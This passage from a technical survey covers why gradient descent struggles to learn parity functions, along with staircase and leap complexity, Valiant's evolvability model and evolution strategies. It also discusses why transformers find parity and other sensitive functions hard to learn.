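A parity on n = 50 bits could depend on any of 19,600 subsets of three bits, or any of about 10^10 subsets of ten. If training takes around n^(k−1) steps, as the theory below predicts, then three hidden bits need about 2,500 steps and ten need about 2 × 10^15, ignoring constant factors. At a million steps a second, ten bits would take about 60 years. A program written for parities of ten bits could test every subset on about 40 examples, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer. Gradient descent can therefore be much slower than brute force on this problem, though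 it doesn't require knowing in advance that the target is a parity.

### Progress under a flat loss curve

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think this pattern does not come from a random search that eventually finds the right subset. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but in a million runs they saw no early successes. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider should speed up a random search, since more units could try more subsets, but beyond a certain width adding units made no difference, even with millions of them.

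At the start of training, the full gradient already differs slightly between bits in the hidden subset and the other bits. For example, a unit might output the sum of its input bits if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, where each bit is +1 or −1 and all the weights start at 1. For a loss that rewards agreement between the output and the label y, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of y·xᵢ over all input vectors, with the product replaced by 0 when the sum is not positive. If bit i belongs to the hidden subset, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise it adds a bit and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The sum is positive when a majority of the bits are +1, and the majority function correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits.

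With 51 inputs and four hidden bits, the gradient is about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. If the starting weights stay fixed, averaging over a little more than 20 million examples is enough to distinguish the relevant weights from the irrelevant ones. A learner that checked all 249,900 four-input subsets would need only about 25 examples. The gradient method needs far more because each example contributes so little to the averages it depends on.

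While the loss is flat, the relevant weights grow steadily and the irrelevant ones move in no consistent direction. The loss visibly falls only once the relevant weights have grown larger than the rest. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it rose throughout the plateau in a way that clearly differed from training on random labels.

They also proved that a plateau must occur in a simplified network. The network splits the inputs into k blocks, each with one hidden bit, takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the sums. Suppose k = 3 and the relevant weights all start at 1. With very small steps, each relevant weight v grows at the rate v², so at time t it equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If each block has 10,000 inputs, the irrelevant ones add noise of about 100 to its sum. The network's error is still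 above 49% when v reaches 34, at about t = 0.97. So the loss curve is almost flat for 97% of the run, even though the weights grow steadily.

For an ordinary network with one hidden layer, the proof that training succeeds requires batches on the order of n^k examples and special starting weights of +1 and −1. The experiments also succeeded with smaller batches and other starting weights, conditions the proof does not cover. They also show that a flat loss is weak evidence that training has failed, unless the researcher knows how long to wait.

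### Staircases

High degree doesn't make a function hard if training can reach it in small steps. Compare two targets on ±1 inputs:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The functions x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is −1 or 1, both have degree three. The first is a parity of three bits. The second has labels of −3, −1, 1 or 3, which correlate with x₁ on its own, so gradient descent starts learning x₁ immediately. Once some units respond strongly to x₁, the gradient also starts to change the weights on x₂, because the product x₁x₂ correlates with the labels too. Learning x₂ then allows the network to learn x₃ in the same way. The average squared error can fall from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. For x₁x₂x₃, the error stays at 1 until the network learns all three bits together.

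Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, tested this with two functions of degree 10 on 30 bits. One was the parity of ten bits, and the other was the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + …, whose last term is the same parity. A five-layer residual network (whose layers add their output to their input), trained with the same settings on both, learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the staircase's terms in order, from shortest to longest.

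They also proved that networks with randomly placed connections can learn such functions in polynomial time if every term of two or more bits contains another term with one bit fewer. The proof covers a version of SGD that trains one unit at a time, with squaring as the activation function. These networks have no learning algorithm built in by hand, unlike the ones used to prove the universality theorem.

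### Leap complexity

Real functions may have some steps missing. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines leap complexity to measure the largest gap that training has to cross. A function of Boolean inputs can be written as a sum of products of bits. For each order of the products, we can find the largest number of bits that any one product adds to those already seen. The leap complexity is the smallest value of this number over all orders.

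The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one new bit, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. Majority on three bits also has leap 1, since its three single-bit terms already introduce every bit in its degree-3 term.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function with leap L on d inputs, and about d steps if L is 1. This gives the following rough figures for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

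| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁴ |
| x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 5 | 10⁸ |
| x₁⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 10¹⁸ |

Adding one intermediate term to the parity of ten bits cuts the estimated training time by a factor of ten billion. In an experiment with d = 100, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on a sum of four terms, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the bits of the one before. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, as the network learned each term in turn. The largest leap was 5, so a function of degree 14 took roughly the time the conjecture gives for a parity of five bits.

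The conjecture covers targets that depend on a fixed number of bits while the number of irrelevant bits grows, and it allows rare exceptions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, with two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. For leap 1, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn targets that depend on a fixed number of bits in a number of steps proportional to d.

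Leap has limited practical use because it depends only on which terms are present, while on real tasks their size matters as much. The function x₁x₂x₃ + 0.000001(x₁ + x₁x₂) has leap 1, but its lower-degree terms are too small to affect any realistic training run. A random table on a few bits also nearly always has leap 1, because its coefficients are rarely exactly zero.

### Biased inputs

The parity results mostly assume that all inputs are equally likely. If they are not, the same parity may have a staircase structure. Barak and colleagues cite Daniely and Malach (2020), among others, for proofs that neural networks can learn parities efficiently when the input distribution is favourable.

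A simple bias shows how this can happen. Suppose that each bit is independently +1 three-quarters of the time, so its average is ½. We write xᵢ = ½ + uᵢ, where uᵢ averages zero. The parity of three bits becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = ⅛ + ¼(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + ½(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃.

This contains every lower term, so each hidden bit now correlates with the label on its own, while the irrelevant bits still don't. A learner can therefore test the bits one at a time instead of testing subsets. With ten hidden bits out of 50, it tests 50 correlations instead of about 10^10 subsets.

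The signal weakens as the number of hidden bits grows. Each hidden bit's covariance with the label is 0.19 when k = 3 but only 0.0015 when k = 10, where picking out the hidden bits would take around 20 million examples. With a stronger bias, such as each bit being +1 in 95% of inputs, the covariance at k = 10 would be about 0.07. A function's degree is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to learn unless we also know which inputs the learner will see.

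Some input distributions also make functions other than parity easier to learn. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that for one family of distributions, a gradient-based method learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues point out that the network's architecture in that work has to match the circuit it is learning.

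### One fixed parity

Most of the hardness results concern a parity drawn at random, or the hardest one for a given learner. They don't explain why training also fails on a single parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the input bits. No fixed function is hard for every learner, because a learner could have it built in. If a fixed function is hard for gradient descent, the reason must lie in the network, its starting weights or the way it trains.

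Part of the answer is Abbe and Sandon's symmetry argument that all parities of the same size are equally hard from random starting weights. With symmetric initialisation, the learner therefore faces the difficulty of a whole class of functions even when there is only one target. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) credits Abbe and Boix-Adsera (2022) with a proof along these lines, which works when the class is very large. On 100 bits, there are about 10^29 parities of 50 bits but only one parity of all 100, so symmetry alone can't establish whether the full parity is hard.

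Shoshani and Shamir filled this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training starts from random Gaussian weights, and each step uses the average gradient over all inputs plus Gaussian noise. The loss is the negative of the average product of output and label, so it is −1 for a network that computes the parity exactly and 0 for one that has learned nothing. For any fixed parity on s bits, they prove that this loss stays within e^(−s/18) of zero with high probability, unless the number of steps or another quantity such as the width is exponential in s.

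The proof uses the correlation between a weighted majority vote and the parity, which largely determines the gradient. For a plain majority of 101 bits, with equal weights, the relevant average is about 0.04. For weights drawn from a bell curve, it is typically below 0.00001. Equal weights, the kind of start that Barak and colleagues analysed, therefore give gradient descent a much stronger signal. Abbe and Boix-Adsera likewise showed that a network with bump-shaped activation functions and whole-number starting weights can make slight progress on parities. Seemingly minor details of the starting weights can therefore matter a great deal.

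The theorem's constants are too weak to explain the failures at 30 bits. With noise of standard deviation 1, a thousand steps and a network just wide enough to represent the parity, its conditions hold only for parities of about 1,700 bits or more. The result also depends on the architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, can solve the full parity because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

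### Whether natural tasks have steps

Gradient descent will do well on the tasks people care about if those tasks resemble staircases, and badly if they contain large leaps. Barak and colleagues did not settle how much tasks such as language processing and program synthesis contain parity-like parts. The evidence either way is indirect.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues cite experiments in which simple networks trained on many real data sets first fitted a linear classifier and then improved on it. A learner climbing a staircase would begin in the same way, but a linear start doesn't show that the later steps are small. The image classifier that detects cars from wheels and windows also suggests a staircase. A photograph with a wheel in it is more likely to show a car, so each part is useful before the network has found the others, unlike a single bit of a parity. It is a plausible conjecture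 that language models may have a further advantage, because they learn to predict many kinds of text at once, and features learned for easy predictions might serve as steps towards harder ones.

The success of trained networks adds little, because researchers seldom publish the problems on which the loss stayed flat.

The simplest way to get better evidence is to add irrelevant inputs to a real task and measure how much longer training takes. If the leap conjecture carries over, doubling the total number of inputs should roughly double the number of steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and multiply it by 4 for a leap of 3 and by 16 for a leap of 5. The result would be only a rough estimate of the leap, because the conjecture assumes independent inputs and a fully connected network, while real inputs are rarely independent and most networks for images or text are not fully connected.

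A more direct test would remove the lower steps of the staircase. Researchers could fit a simple model to the task, reweight the examples so that the model's predictions no longer correlate with the labels, and train a new network on the reweighted data. The step was unnecessary if the network learned about as fast as before, but necessary if learning stalled and then resumed when the researchers restored the examples' original weights. Repeating this with progressively richer models would show how high the staircase goes and where it has gaps.

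Abbe and Sandon suggest a quantity that would help to identify a missing first step: the squared correlation between the target and the output of a random network, averaged over many such networks. They conjecture that if this average shrinks faster than any polynomial as the inputs get longer, training from a random start will fail, even without added noise. On a real task, researchers could estimate it before training and again after removing each step. With a million labelled examples, they could not reliably detect correlations much below 0.001, but these would also be hard for a network training on the same examples to detect.

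To avoid counting only successes, researchers would need to choose tasks before knowing whether networks can learn them. They could, for instance, take a random sample of functions from widely used software, run each one on realistic inputs, and train the same network on each function's inputs and outputs. The share of functions on which the loss never falls would be a rough upper limit on how common large leaps are in that software, since some of those runs might only have needed more time.

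## What evolutionary learners can acquire

Feldman and Valiant observe in *The Learning Power of Evolution* that attempts to find learning power in evolution beyond that of gradient descent have not succeeded. Such power might seem plausible because biological evolution has produced eyes and brains, and learners that mutate and select don't need a gradient, whereas gradient descent makes little progress when no small change to the weights noticeably improves the loss. But in the model that Feldman, Valiant and others have studied, evolution is a restricted form of learning from averages.

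### Valiant's model of evolution

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as learning in which only a candidate's total score affects what happens next. In Feldman and Valiant's example, each of the roughly 20,000 human genes has a regulatory region that determines, from the levels of the other proteins, whether the cell makes that gene's protein. The target function gives the best choice for every combination of levels, and evolution must find DNA that computes something close to it.

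The model has four parts:

1. A representation is a way of writing down candidate functions, as DNA does.
2. Each candidate r has a set of mutations, which includes r itself. Each mutation has a probability, and the size of the set can grow only polynomially with the number of inputs n and with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance. This reflects the limited size of a population.
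3. The performance of r is the average of f(x)r(x), where f is the target and both functions output +1 or −1. A perfect candidate has a performance of 1, and one that does no better than a coin toss has 0. Evolution estimates performance from polynomially many random examples.
4. Selection compares each mutation's estimated performance with that of r. A mutation is beneficial if it scores higher by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if the two scores differ by less than t. If there are beneficial mutations, one of them becomes the next candidate. Otherwise a neutral one does.

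A class of functions is evolvable over a given distribution of inputs if this process very probably reaches performance above 1 − ε in polynomially many generations, for every target in the class and from every starting candidate. The tolerance can't be too small, because a realistic population couldn't detect such small differences in performance. It also can't be arbitrarily large, because evolution could then return to a convenient starting point through one huge loss of performance.

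### Four bits

A conjunction is true only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose the target is the conjunction of the first and fourth of four bits, and the starting candidate uses the second and third. A mutation can add a bit, drop one or swap one for another.

The table shows one sequence of mutations. It gives the number of the 16 inputs on which the candidate agrees with the target, with the performance in brackets. The last column gives the same figures for parities on the same bits.

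| Bits in the candidate | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 10 (0.25) | 8 (0) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 (0.5) | 8 (0) |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13 (0.625) | 8 (0) |
| 1, 3, 4 | 14 (0.75) | 8 (0) |
| 1, 4 | 16 (1) | 16 (1) |

Every step improves the conjunction, so selection can follow this path. The candidate may also pick up irrelevant bits on the way. For example, the empty conjunction is true on every input and has a performance of −0.5. Adding the second bit, which is irrelevant, raises this to 0, but only because the target is usually false and the candidate now outputs "false" more often. Once the candidate contains all the relevant bits, dropping an irrelevant one improves performance.

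When the target is a parity function, every wrong candidate is neutral, even one that is a single mutation away from the target, so the search is random. A random search would soon find the target among the 16 parities on four bits, but not among the 2^100 parities on 100 bits.

Valiant proves that conjunctions without negated bits are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. Evolution takes on the order of n log(n/ε) generations, and (n/ε)⁶ examples are enough, up to a constant factor. For 100 bits and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is about 760 generations and 6 × 10¹⁹ examples. A better analysis might show that far fewer examples are enough, but this proof alone doesn't make evolution on 100 bits look practical.

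Negated bits can trap the same procedure. Suppose the target requires five bits to be 1 and the candidate requires the same five to be 0. The two functions are never true on the same input until all five requirements are corrected, so performance stays at 0.875 through the first four corrections. During those four, fitness provides no more guidance than it does for parity. Valiant shows that conjunctions with negated bits are evolvable if evolution can always start from the empty conjunction.

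### Feldman's equivalence

Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when correlational statistical queries are enough to learn it efficiently. One direction is straightforward because a candidate's performance is its correlation with the target, so a learner that can query correlations can simulate evolution.

The proof of the other direction has to show that evolution can simulate a learner that makes such queries. Roughly, the genome stores the answers so far. To test whether a function g correlates with the target, the procedure includes a mutation that mixes a little of g into the candidate's behaviour and records "yes". If the correlation is high enough, that mutation is beneficial and takes over. Otherwise, a variant that records "no" can survive. This construction is valid in the model but is a poor description of how organisms evolve.

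If the input distribution is fixed, the theorem implies that every class known to be learnable from statistical queries is also evolvable. As the argument about parity showed, the part of a query that isn't a correlation doesn't depend on the labels, so its answer can be built into the procedure in advance. Evolution is weaker if one procedure must work for every distribution. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, cites Feldman's proofs that two basic classes, linear separators and decision lists, are then not even weakly evolvable, meaning that evolution can't reliably do noticeably better than chance. Linear separators compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and decision lists are chains of if–then rules. Ordinary algorithms learn both efficiently.

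The choice of fitness measure also matters. Suppose that candidates can output any number between −1 and 1, and that fitness depends on the average squared error:

average of (f − r)² = 1 − 2 × (average of f·r) + average of r².

If r outputs only +1 or −1, the last term is always 1. If r can output values in between, that term depends on which inputs occur, so the score also carries information about the input distribution. Feldman showed that evolution can match all statistical query learning under some measures, but only the correlational kind under others. He also found a simple mutation procedure that evolves conjunctions under every distribution when performance is measured by squared error. Its mutations slightly adjust how much each bit contributes to the output, subject to a limit on the total.

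### Selection compared with gradients

For squared error, the part of a full-batch gradient that depends on the labels also consists of answers to correlational queries, one for each weight. A fitness score is the answer to a single query about the whole candidate. Selection therefore uses the same kind of information as full-batch gradient descent, but less of it at a time.

Feldman's later constructions closely resemble projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a gradient step and then moves the result back into the permitted range. If a function g has a correlation of at least γ with the difference between the target and the current candidate, adding γg to the candidate reduces its average squared error by at least γ². The procedure then clips any output outside the range from −1 to 1 and repeats.

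SGD can exceed the limits on learning from averages because a small batch can reveal an exact example. Valiant's model of evolution doesn't gain this advantage by scoring candidates on fewer examples, because it draws separate random examples for each candidate. The probability of any particular score therefore depends only on the candidate's true performance. For instance, every wrong parity scores +1 or −1 with equal probability on a single example.

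This result depends on candidates not sharing examples. Suppose 101 candidates were all scored on the same 100-bit example, with one always answering +1 and each of the others copying a different bit. The first score would be the label y, and the others would be y times each bit. A learner could recover the whole example from these scores, and a little over 100 such examples are enough for Gaussian elimination. But a learner that only keeps the best scorer does not combine the scores this way.

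Evolvable classes have an advantage when labels are unreliable. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020) proved in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* that these classes remain efficiently learnable even when the probability of a wrong label varies between inputs and is very close to one half for some, provided such inputs aren't too common.

### Recombination and successive targets

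Sexual reproduction lets a population combine mutations that arose in different individuals. Suppose a conjunction lacks eight relevant bits. A single lineage that adds one bit per generation needs eight generations. If eight individuals each add a different bit, three rounds of pairing could, in the ideal case, combine all eight.

*Evolution with Recombination* (Kanade, 2011) shows that recombination can reduce the number of generations exponentially for conjunctions and linear separators under certain distributions, although it needs a larger population. The gain is in speed, and recombination does little to help evolution find a parity on many bits, because recombining two wrong parities almost always gives another wrong parity, with the same performance of 0.

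A series of changing targets can help more. Valiant suggests that evolution goes through stages, in which functions that evolved for one purpose become inputs to later ones. A parity of 50 bits could evolve if the environment first rewarded matching one of its bits, then the parity of that bit and a second, and so on. At each stage, evolution would have to find only one more bit, so about 100 mutations would cover the possibilities. These targets form a staircase whose steps are rewarded one after another. This works only if the environment supplies the intermediate targets, and the theory doesn't predict how often that happens.

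### A simulation of six classes

In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) ran a version of Valiant's model on inputs of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 bits. They scored candidates on 1,000 examples per generation, with a tolerance of 0.01, and counted a run as successful if performance passed 0.95 on 5,000 validation examples. The table gives results for equally likely inputs, and percentages show the share of runs that succeeded.

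| Class | Standard rules | No neutral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions and disjunctions, no negated bits | About 1 generation at every size | 1–2 generations at every size |
| Conjunctions, negated bits allowed | 80% at 10 bits | 40% at 10 bits |
| Disjunctions, negated bits allowed | 40% at 10 bits | 80% at 10 bits |
| Majority | 60% at 50 bits | 60% at 10 bits, 0% from 20 bits up |
| Parity | Success only at 5 bits | No successes |

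Fidalgo and Ye conclude that neutral mutations are essential for crossing flat stretches of the fitness landscape. Their results for majority support this, but those for negated bits do not. Without neutral mutations, the success rate halved for conjunctions and doubled for disjunctions. Exchanging true and false turns one class into the other, so the two should evolve equally well when all inputs are equally likely, and the differences between them probably reflect chance. The paper gives the number of runs for the restricted versions as five in one place and 30 in another, and the limit on generations as either 500 or 1,000.

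The tolerance adds further noise. With 1,000 examples, the estimated performance of a poor candidate is typically off by about 0.03, three times the tolerance, so many of the mutations that counted as beneficial probably did so by chance.

Some targets may also have been too easy. A conjunction of six or more bits is so rarely true that a candidate that always answers "false" has a performance of at least 0.969, which passes the test. If the random targets used about half of the available bits, nearly all targets with 20 or more available bits would have been this easy, but fewer than half of those with 10. That would help explain why the classes with negated bits had trouble only at 10 bits, which Fidalgo and Ye attribute to especially large neutral plateaus at that size. The parity result agrees with the theory but adds little to it, because five bits have only 32 parities, few enough for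 a blind search to find the target.

### Estimating a direction from scores

Evolution strategies use fitness scores more fully than selection does. Starting from weights w, the method creates N copies, adds random noise σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, and measures each copy's fitness F. It then moves the weights in the direction

(1/Nσ) × [F(w + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(w + σε_N)ε_N].

Changes that score well therefore count for more. With one weight and two opposite changes of size σ, the formula gives the difference between the two scores divided by 2σ, which is the usual estimate of the slope. With many weights and random normal noise, its expected value is the gradient of the average fitness around w. The method needs only the scores, so it also works when the fitness measure, such as a count of correct answers, has no useful gradient of its own.

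The estimate becomes very noisy in large networks. With N copies and d weights, where d is much larger than N, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically around √(N/d). For 30 copies and a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.0002, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

Even so, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) used populations of 30 to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a pretrained model needs to change in relatively few directions, and random movement in the others does little harm. Similarly, Malladi et al. (2023) proved that the speed of a related method can depend on the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably instead of the number of weights.

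*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) reduces the computing resources needed for large populations by building each random change to a weight matrix from two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

None of this helps with learning a parity on many bits from a random start. If the scores are averages over many examples, evolution strategies only estimate a gradient that hardly depends on the target, and they add their own noise. If all the copies share a single example, the strategies approximate a step of SGD, so in principle they could use the same loophole as SGD, but they would need many more evaluations.

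### Language models that propose the mutations

Random changes to the text of a computer program usually break it. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose the changes instead. It keeps a store of programs and their scores, shows some of them to a model and asks for improvements. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve adds promising ones to the store for later rounds. It found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively.

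Much of the inductive bias in such a system comes from how the model proposes programs. If its attempts are independent and each has probability p of producing a working program, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to find one, even if the scores of failed programs give no guidance. A program that would take 2^100 random guesses to find may take only a few attempts from a model trained on similar code. Selection helps further when partly successful programs score higher than useless ones.

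Whether this gets around the limit for parity depends on what data the proposed programs can access. Suppose each proposal is a subset of 100 bits and the system returns only its score. If the correct subset was chosen at random, the model's training doesn't help it guess, and wrong guesses score no better than chance. But a program that can read the training examples can use Gaussian elimination, which works only if the labels are reliable. The limit doesn't apply to such a program because it doesn't learn from averages.

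## Which functions transformers resist learning

A learner's architecture affects what it can learn, as does the way it uses data. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave the best-known early example in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, where each feature can be any function of some of the input bits. They proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one feature depends on all n bits.

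The proof averages the perceptron's total over all reorderings of the bits. Reordering doesn't change parity, so the averaged total still gives the right answer. It depends only on k, the number of ones. If no feature reads more than m bits, the averaged total is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. As k goes from 0 to n, this polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, so m must be at least n. For majority, it has to cross only once, and features that read one bit each are enough.

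Another layer removes this limit. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network that David Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. It has n units, which check whether k, the number of ones in the input, is at least 1, 2, and so on up to n. The output unit adds the results of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

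### Averaging over positions

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one per position. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the positions, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. A small feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately.

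Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n bits, k of which are ones. The average is k/n, and flipping one bit changes it by 1/n. To tell whether k is even or odd on 100 bits, later layers must turn 0.50 into "even", 0.51 into "odd" and 0.52 into "even" again. A 1% error in the average turns 0.50 into 0.505, halfway between a value that means "even" and one that means "odd". On 1,000 bits, a 0.1% error has the same effect. The head could instead put most of its weight on a few positions, but it would then nearly ignore the rest.

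Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved limits for both hard and soft attention. With hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the input bits can draw the heads' attention to those bits, so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. Parity depends on every bit, so a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads must fail to compute it on long enough inputs.

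Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over input positions. Hahn showed that if the network's other operations are smooth, changing one symbol changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length. On long inputs, the network must therefore give "odd" almost the same probability whether the number of ones is odd or even. Hahn did not rule out that this probability could still fall on the correct side of one half every time. He also noted that a transformer could be perfect up to any chosen maximum length, though its weights or its number of layers or heads would have to grow with that maximum.

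### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) for inputs of any length. In the first layer, a head computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length of the string. The feedforward network at each position i then checks whether i equals k, which marks position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, so the difference between their results shows whether k is odd. The transformer was right on every test string, with lengths from 1 to 1,000.

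As Hahn's theorem predicts, the transformer gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. With n = 100 and a typical setting, it gives "odd" a probability of about 0.50004 when that is correct and 0.49996 when it is not. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers in a vector to a fixed spread, can remove this problem by magnifying small differences. But practical implementations add a small constant to the formula for numerical stability, which limits the magnification.

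Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads under many settings, and none learned parity. They also varied the one weight that computes k/n in their own solution. The loss oscillated so fast near the weight's correct value that even a small error would be hard for gradient descent to correct.

Averaging can also cause trouble when only one bit matters. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string. After training on strings of 10 bits, the networks did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. An attention head that scores the first position 5 higher than every other position puts 94% of its weight there when the string has 10 positions, but only 13% when it has 1,000. Multiplying all scores by log n, where n is the string's length, fixed this. The same change improved translation from English to Vietnamese when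 the training sentences had at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the test sentences were longer. Translation quality rose from 11.4 to 12.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

The parity construction needed to know the input's length in advance, and later ones relied on other unusual features. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes these assumptions with a four-layer transformer that uses ordinary soft attention and no layer normalisation. It also proves that one layer is not enough. A one-layer transformer's answer depends on a fixed number of weighted sums of the input bits, however long the input, so its average sensitivity can grow only about as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors, while that of parity is n. Like the limit Minsky and Papert found, this one disappears with a few more layers. Transformers of realistic depth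 can represent parity, so their failure to learn it in training needs another explanation.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain these failures by the shape of the loss around a solution. Small changes to the weights barely affect the loss at a flat minimum but raise it steeply at a sharp one.

They first prove that a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification to compute a sensitive function. Their bound, leaving out a term that is tiny for long inputs, is

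C × (average squared magnification) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n),

where C grows with the size of the weights. The table gives the right-hand side for three functions.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Average sensitivity, 10,001 bits | Right-hand side, 101 bits | Right-hand side, 10,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Majority | 8 | 80 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
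| Parity | 101 | 10,001 | 4.7 | 33 |

For parity, the requirement keeps growing with the input length. For majority it slowly shrinks, so the bound gives no reason to expect trouble.

Strong magnification is fragile because layer normalisation magnifies most when the numbers it receives are nearly equal, and a random change to the weights usually spreads them out. The magnification then collapses, and the network loses its sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the weights. For functions whose outputs are +1 and −1, they prove that for very long inputs sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. The ratio of average sensitivity to n is always 1 for parity. A sharpness of 1 is as bad as replacing every answer with 0, which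 carries no information. For majority, the ratio is 0.08 on 101 bits and 0.008 on 10,001, and it tends to zero as the input grows.

The theorem describes a limit and gives no number for any particular length, so Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For each function and length, they used ten random starts and kept only the runs that learned the function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped exactly when the loss dropped.

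Hahn and Rofin also tested which functions transformers favour. They drew random Boolean functions on ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had it label all 1,024. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the difference was greatest with the smallest training sets. When they trained new transformers to fit each function on all 1,024 inputs, those fitting the learned functions also reached flatter minima than those fitting the true ones. This is an inductive bias towards low sensitivity. It fits the volume hypothesis, because a solution occupies little of the weight space if small random changes to the weights destroy it.

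Their explanation accounts for more of the evidence than Hahn's earlier theorem, which seemed to imply that the first bit should be hard too. But it describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, and some runs found the sharp minima at 25 bits. Their theorem also assumes that every position can attend to every other, whereas in most language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

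### Degree and the number of terms

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use flatness to bound the error on new inputs. A solution is flat if it still works after random noise is added to its weights. A flat solution's weights don't need to be specified precisely, so a short description of them is enough, and fewer examples are needed to guarantee that the solution generalises.

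A transformer can be built by hand for any function whose expansion into parities has ω terms of degree D, as long as ω is no larger than the input length. One attention head gathers the bits of each term, a feedforward layer computes the term's parity, and a second attention layer adds up the terms. The network's sharpness is at most on the order of ωD³, so going from one term of degree 1 to 20 terms of degree 5 multiplies the bound by 2,500.

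The error bound applies to an idealised low-sharpness learner, which minimises

training loss + α × (size of the weights) + β × (sharpness),

for some constants α and β. Even this is not quite enough, because such a learner could accept more sharpness in exchange for smaller weights. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore assume separately that the learned solution fits the data and is no worse than their construction in either respect. In their experiments, trained networks beat the construction on both by about two orders of magnitude.

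Those experiments used 20-bit inputs, 8,192 training examples and functions of degree 1 to 5. The gap between training error and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and more steeply for functions with more terms. Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced the degree-5 functions on which training failed, so the results probably understate the difficulty at that degree.

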